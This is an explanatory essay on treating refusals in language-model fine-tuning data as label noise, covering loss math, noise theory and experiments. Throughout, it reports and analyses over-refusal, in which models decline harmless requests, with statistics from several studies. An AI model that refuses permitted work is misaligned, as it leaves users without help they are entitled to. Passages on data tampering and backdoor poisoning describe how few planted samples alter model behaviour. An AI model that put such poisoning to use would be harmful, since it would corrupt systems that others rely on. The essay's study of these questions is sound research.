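# Safety refusals in fine-tuning data as structured label noise

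## What refusal targets are and what would make them label noise

Large language models learn to follow instructions from examples that each pair a request with a response to imitate. Developers usually include some refusals among the responses so that the model will decline to help with dangerous tasks, such as building a bomb. A *refusal target* is a training response that declines the request, and the *refusal share* is the fraction of examples whose response is a refusal. The share is usually small, but its effects can be large. Models trained this way sometimes refuse harmless requests, and some score lower on mathematics or reasoning.

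Statisticians have long studied learning with label noise, which means training on data where some of the labels are wrong. A refusal in a set of mostly helpful answers looks a little like a wrong label, so the theory might predict when refusals do damage. Whether the comparison holds depends on what counts as a "wrong" refusal, which is harder to define than a wrong label on a photograph.

### Fine-tuning and its loss

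A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a huge body of general text and trains it further on the pairs of requests and responses. For a request $x$ and a target response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training tries to minimise the cross-entropy loss

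$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}.$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $|D|$ is the number of examples in it, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the target's next token given the request and the target's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Each training step adjusts the parameters to make the target's tokens more probable. The sum usually excludes the request's tokens. For example, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) computes the loss on the response alone.

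The formula treats a refusal like any other response. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, apply the same loss to a training set that combines general and safety examples. They use 20,000 pairs from Alpaca, a public instruction set, and 1,000 harmful requests for which GPT-4o wrote refusals, so refusals make up just under 5% of the set. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, use 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, or 20% safety data. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), safety data makes up 1.6% of one of the fine-tuning sets for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, and some of that data consists of harmless requests. These shares count examples, but the loss is summed over tokens, so a two-sentence refusal carries less total weight than a page of worked algebra, though its first token counts as much as any other.

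### Where the refusals come from

Developers include many refusals in fine-tuning data deliberately. Reflection AI gave a model the company's written safety policy and a request, and had it produce several candidate responses with their reasoning. A second model discarded candidates that complied with harmful requests or refused benign ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning to avoid reciting the policy, and the developers removed the policy from the prompt before training. The requests included jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

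Other refusals are inherited from another model. Developers often have an existing "teacher" model write the responses that a new model trains on, and when the teacher declines, its refusal goes into the data unless someone removes it. *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2023) searched its teacher's output for phrases such as "As an AI ..." and dropped the matches, which made up 1–2% of the samples. A search like this misses refusals with unexpected wording.

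von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, looked for refusals in public datasets. They collected 4,894 instances from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of conversations with chatbots, 1,315 from the instruction set OpenOrca, 884 from ShareGPT and 120 from Alpaca. Their method started from a few known refusals and kept sampling similar texts, so the counts do not give refusal shares. They do suggest that "general" training data, Alpaca included, is seldom quite free of refusals.

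The third source is the model's lack of knowledge. A model may invent answers to questions it cannot answer, and Zhang and colleagues proposed to train against this. They first ran the model on every question in a training set and marked each question as certain if the model's answer matched the known one, and uncertain otherwise. In the main version of their method, the training response keeps the correct answer and adds "I am unsure" after it, so it is hardly a refusal. A variant replaces the answer with the expression of uncertainty. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) also replaces the answer, using "I don't know" as the target for questions outside the model's knowledge.

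von Recum and colleagues call these "cannot" refusals and the safety ones "should not" refusals. Some requests belong to both families, such as a request for a gory picture put to a model that produces only text. The distinction still matters for training. In the experiments of *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second lost a good deal of general capability, while the opposite order preserved it. There is also a difference in what makes the refusal right. "I don't know" may be the right target for one model and the wrong one for a better-informed model on the same question, so a knowledge refusal can turn into an error simply because someone copied it from a teacher to a student.

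### The decision and the wording

A training response records two things at once: whether to answer, and what words to use. von Recum and colleagues define a function that takes a conversation and its response and returns 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 if it is not. Write $d$ for that value. Since the request and response together fix $d$, the probability of the whole response splits into two factors, and the loss on one example splits into two terms:

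$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\log \pi_\theta(d \mid x)}_{\text{decision}} \; \underbrace{-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, d)}_{\text{wording}}.$$

In the first term, $\pi_\theta(d \mid x)$ is the total probability of all responses that make the same choice as the target. The second term measures how improbable the target's wording is, given that choice. The split follows from elementary probability, but using it to apply label-noise theory is an inference, not a published result.

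Label-noise theory usually assumes a short list of classes, so it applies most directly to the decision, which has two classes, *answer* and *refuse*. It applies only by extension to the wording of the response, because a request such as "Explain photosynthesis" has countless good answers, and the theory would need a class for every possible string of text.

Some training schemes, such as the one in *Refusal Tokens* (2024), start each response with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an ordinary reply. Ordinary data has no such token, but the opening words of a response serve much the same purpose. Lu and colleagues restrict their analysis to the first token of the response because earlier work found that this token largely determines how safe the rest will be.

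A response can also refuse a request without using the usual refusal wording. Kim and Kim divide a typical refusal into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot ...") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained one model on rationales only. When asked how to blow up a house, it declined without saying that it could not assist. It replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous, and suggested professional help for problems with the home.

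Dividing responses into answers and refusals is a simplification. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a scoring guide that runs from 0, a full and direct answer, to 10, a refusal with a lecture. Answers with needless warnings and answers to an easier version of the question fall in between. Reflection AI uses three outcomes (answered, pivoted and refused) and groups pivots with refusals, so a pivot passes on a harmful request and fails on a harmless one. Counting wrong refusals requires first deciding which responses count as refusals, and a stricter standard for what counts as an answer gives a higher count.

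### What label noise is

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) defines three quantities. $X$ is the input, $Y$ is its correct label, and $\widetilde{Y}$ is the label that the dataset records. The learner trains only on $X$ and $\widetilde{Y}$, but its success depends on how well it predicts $Y$. For refusals, $X$ is the request, $Y$ is the correct decision on whether to refuse, and $\widetilde{Y}$ is the decision in the training response.

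A *transition matrix* describes how the correct labels turn into recorded ones. It is a table of probabilities with one row for each correct label and one column for each recorded label:

$$T_{ij}(x) = P(\widetilde{Y} = j \mid Y = i,\, X = x).$$

Each row sums to 1, and a dataset without errors has 1s on the diagonal. With two decisions, the chance of finding a refusal recorded at request $x$ is

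$$P(\widetilde{Y}=\text{refuse} \mid x) = P(Y=\text{answer} \mid x)\,T_{\text{answer, refuse}}(x) + P(Y=\text{refuse} \mid x)\,T_{\text{refuse, refuse}}(x).$$

The simplest useful assumption is that one table serves for all inputs. This is *class-conditional noise*: the error rate depends on the correct label and not otherwise on the input. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, call it the most widely used assumption in the field. With invented numbers it might look like this for every request in a dataset:

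| Correct decision | Recorded as answer | Recorded as refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Refuse | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A question about the capital of France and a question about garden weeds then run the same 3% risk of carrying a mistaken refusal.

Under *instance-dependent noise* the error rate depends on the input itself, so each request has its own table. Here is the top row of that table for two requests that both deserve an answer:

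| Request | Recorded as answer | Recorded as refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "How do I kill weeds?" | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The question about weeds is a *look-alike request*, a harmless request whose wording resembles a harmful one. If one in ten answerable requests is like it and the other nine are like the question about France, the average rate of mistaken refusals is again 3%. Counting errors would not distinguish the two datasets, although a model may learn quite different things from them. For both requests, the recorded labels still favour answering. Zhu and colleagues use *relative signal strength* to measure how strongly noisy labels do so at a given input.

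The class-conditional assumption looks doubtful for refusals. The person or model that wrote the refusal had read the request, so mistakes should be more common when requests are easy to misread. Yao and colleagues raise a similar objection about real datasets in general and warn that a single transition matrix can be a poor approximation. More basically, they note that the matrix is not identifiable in general. The recorded labels alone do not determine it, so estimating it requires a further assumption from outside the data.

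The correct label is part of what has to come from outside. Yao and colleagues use street photographs of house numbers as one example. An annotator may record a 7 as a 1, but the house's actual number doesn't depend on who reads the photograph. For a request to a chatbot, there is no comparable fact that settles which response is correct.

### Three clean targets

Calling a refusal noisy means comparing it with a *clean target*, the response that counts as correct. Von Recum and colleagues' classifiers detect whether a response is a refusal, but not whether the model should have refused, which they regard as an ethical judgement that varies with culture, law and personal outlook. Three standards for the clean target are worth comparing: answer everything, follow the developer's intended policy, and follow the judgement of a given group of annotators.

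The table covers three requests. "How do I blow up a house?" is harmful, and the question about weeds is harmless. The third request asks which objects academic studies most often report in cases of self-harm. It comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, and it was among the prompts on which they disagreed strongly. The table gives the correct decision for each request, and the resulting status of a refusal target in the training data, under a developer policy that forbids instructions for violence or self-harm but permits questions about published research.

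| Request | Answer everything | Developer's policy | Majority of the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blowing up a house | Answer; a refusal is noise | Refuse; a refusal is correct | Refuse; a refusal is correct |
| Killing weeds | Answer; a refusal is noise | Answer; a refusal is noise | Answer; a refusal is noise |
| Objects used in self-harm | Answer; a refusal is noise | Answer; a refusal is noise | Depends on who the annotators are |

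The three standards agree only about the weeds.

If the correct response is always an answer, every refusal is an error by definition. This standard is of some use for studying capability, since it compares the trained model with one that always tries to answer. In well-made safety data, nearly every harmful request is paired with a refusal and hardly any harmless ones are, so the error rate under this standard is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for harmless ones. This is extreme instance-dependent noise, but any refusal rule can be written as noise in this way, so it is hard to see what the term "noise" adds.

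The term "noise" is more useful when the clean target is the developer's policy, because it then identifies responses the developer would consider mistakes, such as a refusal to explain how to kill weeds or an answer to the question about blowing up a house. The judge in Reflection AI's pipeline discards both, which removes entries from both off-diagonal cells of the transition matrix. The remaining noise comes from the judge's errors, which are probably mostly close to the boundary between what the policy allows and what it doesn't. Refusals inherited from a teacher model follow the policy of the teacher's developer, so they are noise for the student wherever the two developers' policies differ. One limitation is that a policy may be vague or may not cover a case, which leaves no clean target for comparison.

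A group of annotators can supply a judgement where the policy gives none, but turning that judgement into a label takes some care. The participants in Li and colleagues' study rated harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and nobody asked them whether a chatbot should refuse. Suppose they had been asked and 55 of the 100 favoured refusing the question about self-harm. By majority vote, a refusal would be clean and an answer would be noise. If six of those 55 changed their minds, the majority would favour answering and the labels would swap.

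The clean target could also be the annotators' split itself, 55% *refuse* and 45% *answer*. If each training label comes from one annotator chosen at random, the recorded labels have the same distribution as the correct ones. So there is no label noise in the formal sense, even though two copies of the same request may have opposite labels.

Li and colleagues argue that disagreement about harm is systematic and that averaging it away as noise is a mistake. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and people with more education tended to give lower ones. These effects were small. Annotators' traits alone explained about 2% of the variance in ratings, and about 7% once the model allowed the traits to interact, while prompt features explained 27%. So the choice of annotators shifts the clean target, but much of the variation between people remains unexplained.

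Two cases from *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of how well language models suit Arabic cultural norms, show the difference between a dispute and an error. In the first, three annotators scored a response to a request for a Facebook post on the hijab "and its harms to social peace". Two gave it 5 out of 5 and the third gave it 1, because they disagreed about whether a refusal was the proper response or an evasion. In the second, about the right age for a daughter to live with her boyfriend, the scores were 1, 1 and 5, and the study attributes the 5 to an annotator's mistake. The spread of scores is the same in both cases, but only the second is label noise if the standard is the group's considered judgement.

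### Three kinds of harm

Researchers who report that refusal data "hurts" a model may be measuring any of three different things.

*Over-refusal* means declining a request that the intended policy requires the model to answer. It remains common in current models. Beam, for example, complied with 81.5% of harmless requests in its maker's tests. Fine-tuning data can cause much of this over-refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), safety fine-tuning on adversarial prompts alone raised an 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on plainly benign prompts from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. Control fine-tuning changed the rate by 0.2 percentage points, so the increase came from the safety data rather than from further training in general.

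The second harm is lower *capability scores*, which measure performance on tasks unrelated to safety, such as mathematics or factual questions. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training lowered the scores of models that had already learned to reason at length. It compared two safety datasets and found that the one made of direct refusals restored more safety but also reduced accuracy more. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar decline after ordinary fine-tuning on safety data, and a smaller decline after fine-tuning on a rewritten version of that data.

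Over-refusal can change substantially while average capability scores barely move. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on different versions of the same refusals. On one test, the model answered 39% of look-alike requests when trained on the full refusals and 71% when trained on the rationales alone. Its average over six capability tests went from 54.1 to 53.3, although its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by almost six points. Every version contained safety data, so the comparison doesn't show how the refusals affected capability relative to training without safety data.

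The third harm is *changed behaviour on tasks where nothing is refused*. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) examined how far models attribute minds to themselves, to animals and to objects. It used rating tasks, which contain no harmful request to refuse. The model's ratings for non-human things rose when the researchers removed the internal direction associated with safety training, and they concluded that this training had lowered the ratings. The evidence about refusal targets is indirect, because the researchers altered a finished model instead of comparing models trained with and without refusals.

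Label-noise theory concerns errors in the predicted label. It directly addresses the harm of over-refusal, because the label is the decision whether to refuse and the model gets that decision wrong. Mislabelled decisions alone do not imply that the model will score lower in mathematics or express a different opinion about the minds of animals. Those conclusions also require an assumption about how training on some requests alters the parameters the model uses for others.

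## If refusals fell on requests at random

Suppose every request in a dataset is harmless and has a good answer, but a fraction $r$ of the answers are accidentally replaced with refusals. Each request is equally likely to be affected, whatever its topic. The developer's policy is to answer all of them, so each of these refusals is an error. This random case is a useful baseline because label-noise theory makes its most precise predictions for it, though real mistakes probably cluster on certain kinds of request.

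### The loss-minimising refusal rate

Let $q$ be the probability that the model refuses one of these requests. A fraction $r$ of the training examples add $\log(1/q)$ to the decision part of the loss, and the rest add $\log(1/(1-q))$. The average is

$$L(q) = r\log\frac{1}{q} + (1-r)\log\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

The derivative, $-r/q + (1-r)/(1-q)$, equals zero only at $q = r$, and the loss rises on either side, so the loss-minimising model refuses with probability $r$. With $r = 0.03$, the loss is about 0.135 at $q = 0.03$ and about 0.208 at $q = 0.001$. A model that almost never refuses has the higher loss because each refusal in the data adds a large loss when $q$ is small. The best $q$ is the same for every request, since nothing in a request predicts whether the data pairs it with a refusal.

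Random refusals are harmless in the sense that, while $r$ is below one half, they lower the model's probability of answering but leave it higher than the probability of refusing.

The wording part of the loss hardly changes. Random refusals replace some answers and leave the rest unchanged, so the best way to word an answer, given that the model answers, is the same as before. The model just has slightly fewer answers to learn from, for example 50,440 instead of 52,000 at $r = 0.03$. If a mathematics test counts refusals as wrong, a model that would have scored 80% should now score about 77.6% when it samples its responses, and the drop comes entirely from refusals. This is an inference from the loss function that assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to reach the minimum.

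### Greedy decoding, sampling and long tasks

How often a user sees a refusal depends on the decoding method. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose for now that a single token determines whether the model refuses. At $r = 0.03$, the model then always answers under greedy decoding and refuses 3% of the time under sampling.

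A 3% refusal rate may be only a nuisance in a chat, where the user can ask again. It matters more in a program that calls the model many times. If a task needs 20 calls and any refusal ends it, the chance of completing it is

$$(1 - 0.03)^{20} \approx 0.54.$$

The same task succeeds about 82% of the time at a refusal rate of 1%, 36% at 5% and 12% at 10%.

These figures assume that refusals are independent from call to call. If the model instead refused either all 20 calls or none, the task would succeed 97% of the time. Real programs fall somewhere in between, since their calls often repeat much of the same text. If the program retries each refused call once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, the completion rate rises to about 98%. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours the more probable tokens, also helps. At a temperature of 0.5, the refusal rate drops from 3%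 to about 0.1%.

The claim that greedy decoding always answers can fail, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step instead of comparing the total probabilities of answering and refusing. Suppose every refusal begins with "I'm", while no opening word accounts for more than 2% of answers to "Write me a poem". At $r = 0.03$, "I'm" is the most probable first token, so greedy decoding starts a refusal even though the probability of answering is 97%.

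More generally, let $a$ be the share of refusals that begin with the commonest refusal opening, and $b$ the share of answers that begin with the commonest answer opening. If the two openings differ, greedy decoding starts a refusal when

$$r\,a > (1-r)\,b.$$

When all refusals open the same way ($a = 1$), this happens if $b$ is below about 3% at $r = 0.03$, or below about 11% at $r = 0.10$. A factual question with one obvious answer is fairly safe, but an open-ended request is more exposed. Many chat models begin answers with stock phrases, which raises $b$ and offers some protection.

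### What the noise theorems guarantee

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies how a learner can learn despite random errors in its labels. Its example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past inspections, some of which gave the wrong result. In the model, each label flips independently with the same probability $\eta < 1/2$. The learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels.

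A rule whose true error rate is $e$ disagrees with the noisy labels at an expected rate of

$$\eta(1-e) + (1-\eta)e = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,e.$$

With 3% noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 3% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of inputs disagrees with 12.4%. The noise raises the disagreement rates and narrows the gaps between them but preserves their order, so the best rule on noisy data is also the best rule on clean data. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that the order is preserved even if no rule on the list is perfect.

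The price is a larger sample. Let $N$ be the number of rules and $\eta_b$ a known upper bound on the noise rate. In the version that Diochnos gives, the chosen rule has a true error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of examples is at least

$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta_b)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

The factor $1/(1-2\eta_b)^2$ is only 1.13 at 3% noise, so by this estimate a small share of random errors only slightly increases the amount of data needed. The factor grows to 2.8 at 20% noise and 25 at 40%.

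The theorem fits refusals poorly in two ways. It concerns a learner that counts disagreements, whereas fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy by small adjustments to the parameters. It also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, but in the imagined case they only turn answers into refusals.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) allows the two error rates to differ, which is called class-conditional noise. It assumes that labels flip independently and that the two rates add up to less than 1. The noise-robust methods it proposes also assume that the learner knows the rates or can tune them. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) reports that assuming class-conditional noise has worked in practice even where the noise may vary between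 inputs.

Unequal rates move the point at which the learner switches decisions. Let $p$ be the probability that the correct decision on a request is to refuse, $r$ the rate at which answers become refusals, and $s$ the rate at which refusals become answers. In these terms, Natarajan and colleagues show that the best classifier for the noisy labels refuses when

$$p > \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - r}{1 - r - s},$$

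instead of when $p > \tfrac{1}{2}$. With $r = 0.03$ and $s = 0$, the threshold falls to about 48.5%. For a clearly harmless request $p$ is 0, so the shift makes no difference. It matters for disputed requests. Suppose 45% of annotators would refuse a request and the clean target is the majority's decision, which is to answer. If each training label comes from one annotator at random and the accident then strikes at $r = 0.10$, the recorded share of refusals is $0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.10$, or 50.5%. The noisy data now favours refusing.

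Zhu and colleagues call a problem *immune* to label noise if the most probable noisy label matches the most probable correct label at every input. When each input has one certainly correct label, immunity holds exactly when every correct label is more likely to be recorded as itself than as any other label. For two decisions, this means both error rates must be below one half. When the correct label may be uncertain, only symmetric noise guarantees immunity, and random refusals are not symmetric.

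The same distinction explains the problem with "I'm". If each possible opening word counts as a label, the correct label for a poem is very uncertain, while the refusals all open with "I'm". The guarantee is therefore solid for the choice between answering and refusing clearly harmless requests, but much weaker for a choice among thousands of tokens.

### Finite data and memorisation

The derivation assumes that the model can accurately estimate the refusal rate at each request. But a training set usually contains each request only once, with one response. At $r = 0.03$, a set of 52,000 examples has about 1,560 refusals, and a large model may memorise which requests they belong to. Its decision loss on the training data can then fall below 0.135 towards zero.

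How a model responds to new requests depends on how it generalises. A toy model that copies the decision from the most similar training request refuses 3% of new requests, even without sampling, because 3% of the requests it copies from have refusals. A toy model that takes a majority vote among the three most similar requests refuses only about 0.26%, and one that uses five refuses about 0.026%. Averaging over many similar examples is therefore what protects against random refusals, and a model that memorises single examples loses that protection.

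Neural networks can behave in either way. In image experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a network trained end to end on noisy labels lost accuracy as the noise increased. A simple linear classifier lost much less when it used features from a network trained without those labels. On one image set where people had mislabelled about 40% of the pictures, the linear classifier reached 95.7% accuracy. Language-model fine-tuning resembles both cases. It starts from features learned on a huge body of other text, which should help, but it usually also adjusts them to fit the new examples. The theory does not establish which effect is stronger.

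### An experiment with randomly placed refusals

In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) studied deliberate tampering with training data, but their experiment was close to the imagined accident. They started with 52,000 instructions answered by GPT-4 and replaced between 1% and 10% of the answers with refusals, choosing the examples at random regardless of content. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OPT, an early family of open language models, for three passes over the data. They tested the models using greedy decoding on 15,011 instructions that people had written for a different dataset.

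The study compared two kinds of refusal. In *template refusals*, the assistant always used the same sentence to claim that it was incapable of following the instruction. Another language model wrote the *context-specific refusals*, giving a plausible reason tailored to each request.

Contrary to the simple prediction, greedy decoding produced new refusals at these rates. A model trained on context-specific refusals declined to name the largest US state, saying it had no access to real-time information. Asked how aeroplanes fly, it said it could not provide a detailed answer. The model had seen neither question in training, and Shu and colleagues note that a model trained on the clean data answered such questions well.

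To measure this, they used GPT-3.5-turbo as a judge to count "informative refusals", which decline a request and give a reason. Models trained on context-specific refusals also refused test instructions, and the middle-sized model, with 1.3 billion parameters, learned to do so fastest. Models trained on the template gave fewer informative refusals as its share of the training data rose. They may still have refused more often overall, because the template gives no specific reason and so doesn't count as informative.

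MAUVE, a second measure, gives a rough idea of the template's effect. It compares the distribution of a model's outputs with that of reference answers, and a higher score means a closer match. The columns give the share of examples the researchers replaced.

| Model size | Kind of refusal | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | Template | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
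| 350 million | Context-specific | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 1.3 billion | Template | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 1.3 billion | Context-specific | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | Template | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 6.7 billion | Context-specific | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

At 10%, template refusals lowered every model's score. The largest model's score fell from 0.81 to 0.59, but only to 0.80 with context-specific refusals. The pattern is less clear below 10%. The largest model scored 0.73 with 1% template refusals and 0.84 with 5%, so differences of several hundredths probably mean little.

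A model could refuse often and still get a high MAUVE score, because varied, fluent refusals resemble ordinary answers more closely than one repeated sentence does. The drop at 10% most likely means that the template appeared in many test responses, which is again more than the two-decision calculation allows under greedy decoding.

One explanation comes from the token-level calculation. When refusals make up 10% of the examples, a fixed refusal opening can be more likely than any answer opening used in less than about 11% of the answers. The models may also have memorised the refusals, since each model saw every refusal three times. Or they may have learned something general from the excuses. "I have no access to current information" could seem to apply to almost any factual question, so a model that had learned to produce such excuses could refuse questions quite unlike those in the training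 data. The experiment's reported results include neither sampled refusal rates nor the probability of each opening token, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

The refusals may also have been slightly less random than intended. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the model writing the context-specific refusals did not always follow its instructions. If it declined some questions more often than others, the actual refusals would depend on content, and their share would be slightly below the nominal one.

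The appendix reports almost no damage to general ability, but the tests were poorly suited to detecting it. With 10% of the examples replaced, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.25% on MMLU after training on the template and 25.36% after training on context-specific refusals, compared with 25.39% for the clean version. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the test can't show a loss of knowledge in a model that already performs at chance. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also stayed within one standard deviation of the clean model's. On MT-Bench, which rates open-ended responses out of ten, GPT-4 gave the clean model 2.03, the template model 1.94 and the context-specific model 2.14. These differences are much smaller than the spread in scores between questions.

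The models are also very weak by the standards of 2026. In a related test, Shu and colleagues inserted a brand name into training answers. When they altered 5% or less of the answers, Llama-2 picked up the brand name less readily than the older Llama and OPT models of similar size. Stray refusals might also affect newer models less, but that test did not involve refusals.

### Flipped labels at 20% to 40%

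A more recent study, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), used newer models but much higher error rates. It corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training targets for GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). In a sentiment task, the researchers swapped "positive" and "negative" labels on reviews. In question answering, they replaced the correct answer with the answer to another question. They tested every model on clean data with greedy decoding. The table gives accuracy for the sentiment task and F1 for question answering, where F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer.

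| Task | Model | Clean | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

The sentiment results for the two smaller models look roughly as the theory suggests for a limited sample. Accuracy falls by less than four points at 20% noise and by much more as the rate approaches one half, where the required sample grows quickly. With unlimited data, random flips at any of these rates should not have changed the favoured label.

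Llama-2 does not follow that pattern. Its sentiment accuracy is higher with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, and its question score falls to 52.2 at 30% before recovering to 73.9 at 40%. Random variation between training runs probably explains much of this. The researchers repeated the 40% sentiment run with three other random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. One model scored 95.7%, slightly above its counterpart trained on clean labels, another scored 83.5%, and the third scored 27.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two labels. With variation that large, a single run at each rate cannot establish a trend.

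GPT-2's 75.5% accuracy comes from flipping labels on examples chosen for their influence on the model. Flipping labels at random, at the same 40% rate, gave an accuracy of 82.3%. So with the number of errors fixed, the choice of which labels to flip changed accuracy by about seven points.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of a 3% refusal share. The lowest error rate in the study is almost seven times that, and no task includes refusals. Sentiment labels are also flipped in both directions, and the wrong answers to questions vary widely, whereas refusals all train the model towards the same behaviour. The study measures damage only on the task with the corrupted labels, not on unrelated skills.

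*Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) comes closer to answering that last question. A model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews scored 3.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 48.65% on IMDB film reviews. When the Amazon reviews were deliberately mislabelled, the scores were 4.02% and 48.80%. These scores fit the view that wrong decisions on one task need not damage another, but both models were so poor at these tasks that the comparison would hardly have revealed a loss.

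### Rates below 5%

Other recent experiments also begin well above the usual refusal share. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) varies the share of corrupted reasoning examples from 10% to 100%. *Shape of Thought* (2025) starts at 25%, where flawed mathematical reasoning written by a larger model helped Gemma-2B about as much as correct reasoning written by people. Accuracy fell steadily as the flawed share rose to 100%. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports much greater harm to GPT-4o, whose performance and safety dropped sharply when 10% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect.

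These studies reach different conclusions about how much error a model can tolerate, perhaps because "error" covers such different things. A model may still learn a useful format from a flawed proof, but it may learn a habit of giving bad advice from advice that is subtly wrong. Neither kind of error is much like a refusal, so the 1% and 2% conditions in the OPT experiment remain the closest test of random refusals at realistic rates. A better test would use a current model and sample many responses to each harmless request. If refusals act as random noise, the sampled refusal rate should be close to $r$ and roughly equal across topics.

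Research on backdoors shows why a low share is not reassuring in itself. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of planted documents needed to create a backdoor stayed nearly constant as the training set grew, so the share needed shrank. The same pattern held in fine-tuning.

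Random refusals should affect a model differently from a backdoor, because for every harmless request with a refusal there are many similar ones with answers, which train the model to answer. Hardly any clean examples contain a backdoor's trigger, so little in the data counteracts it. The share of refusals in the whole dataset therefore matters less than their share among requests that the model treats as alike, and that share can be high if the refusals are concentrated on one kind of request.

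## If refusals cluster on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Questions about how to kill weeds, kill a stuck computer program or shoot a photo share words with requests for help with violence. Refusals could cluster on requests with these words if a dataset contains many refusals of violent requests but only a few answers to harmless ones that sound similar.

Unevenness in the error rate matters only where wrong labels outnumber correct ones. Diochnos also analyses malicious label noise, in which an adversary corrupts labels. If one rule on the learner's list is perfect, picking the rule with the fewest disagreements is no harder than under random noise. In the standard version of this model, the adversary can corrupt only randomly selected examples, so the error rate stays below one half at every input. By the same reasoning, an error rate that varies between 0% and 3% does no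 more harm than a uniform 3%.

### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues developed a theory of learning for noise that varies between inputs. Let $c(x)$ be the probability that the correct decision on request $x$ is to answer, and $\tilde c(x)$ the probability that the recorded decision is to answer. With two labels, the relative signal strength at $x$ is

$$M(x) = \max\left\{\frac{\tilde c(x) - \tfrac12}{c(x) - \tfrac12},\; 0\right\}.$$

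The numerator measures how far the recorded labels are from an even split, and the denominator measures this for the correct labels. For a plainly harmless request, $c(x) = 1$, so the strength is $2\tilde c(x) - 1$, or 0 if that is negative.

| Recorded labels that favour answering | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|
| 97% | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0 |

In the last row the fraction is −0.2, which the formula replaces with 0. The measure doesn't distinguish a request with 40% correct labels from one with 4%, because most of the labels are wrong in both cases.

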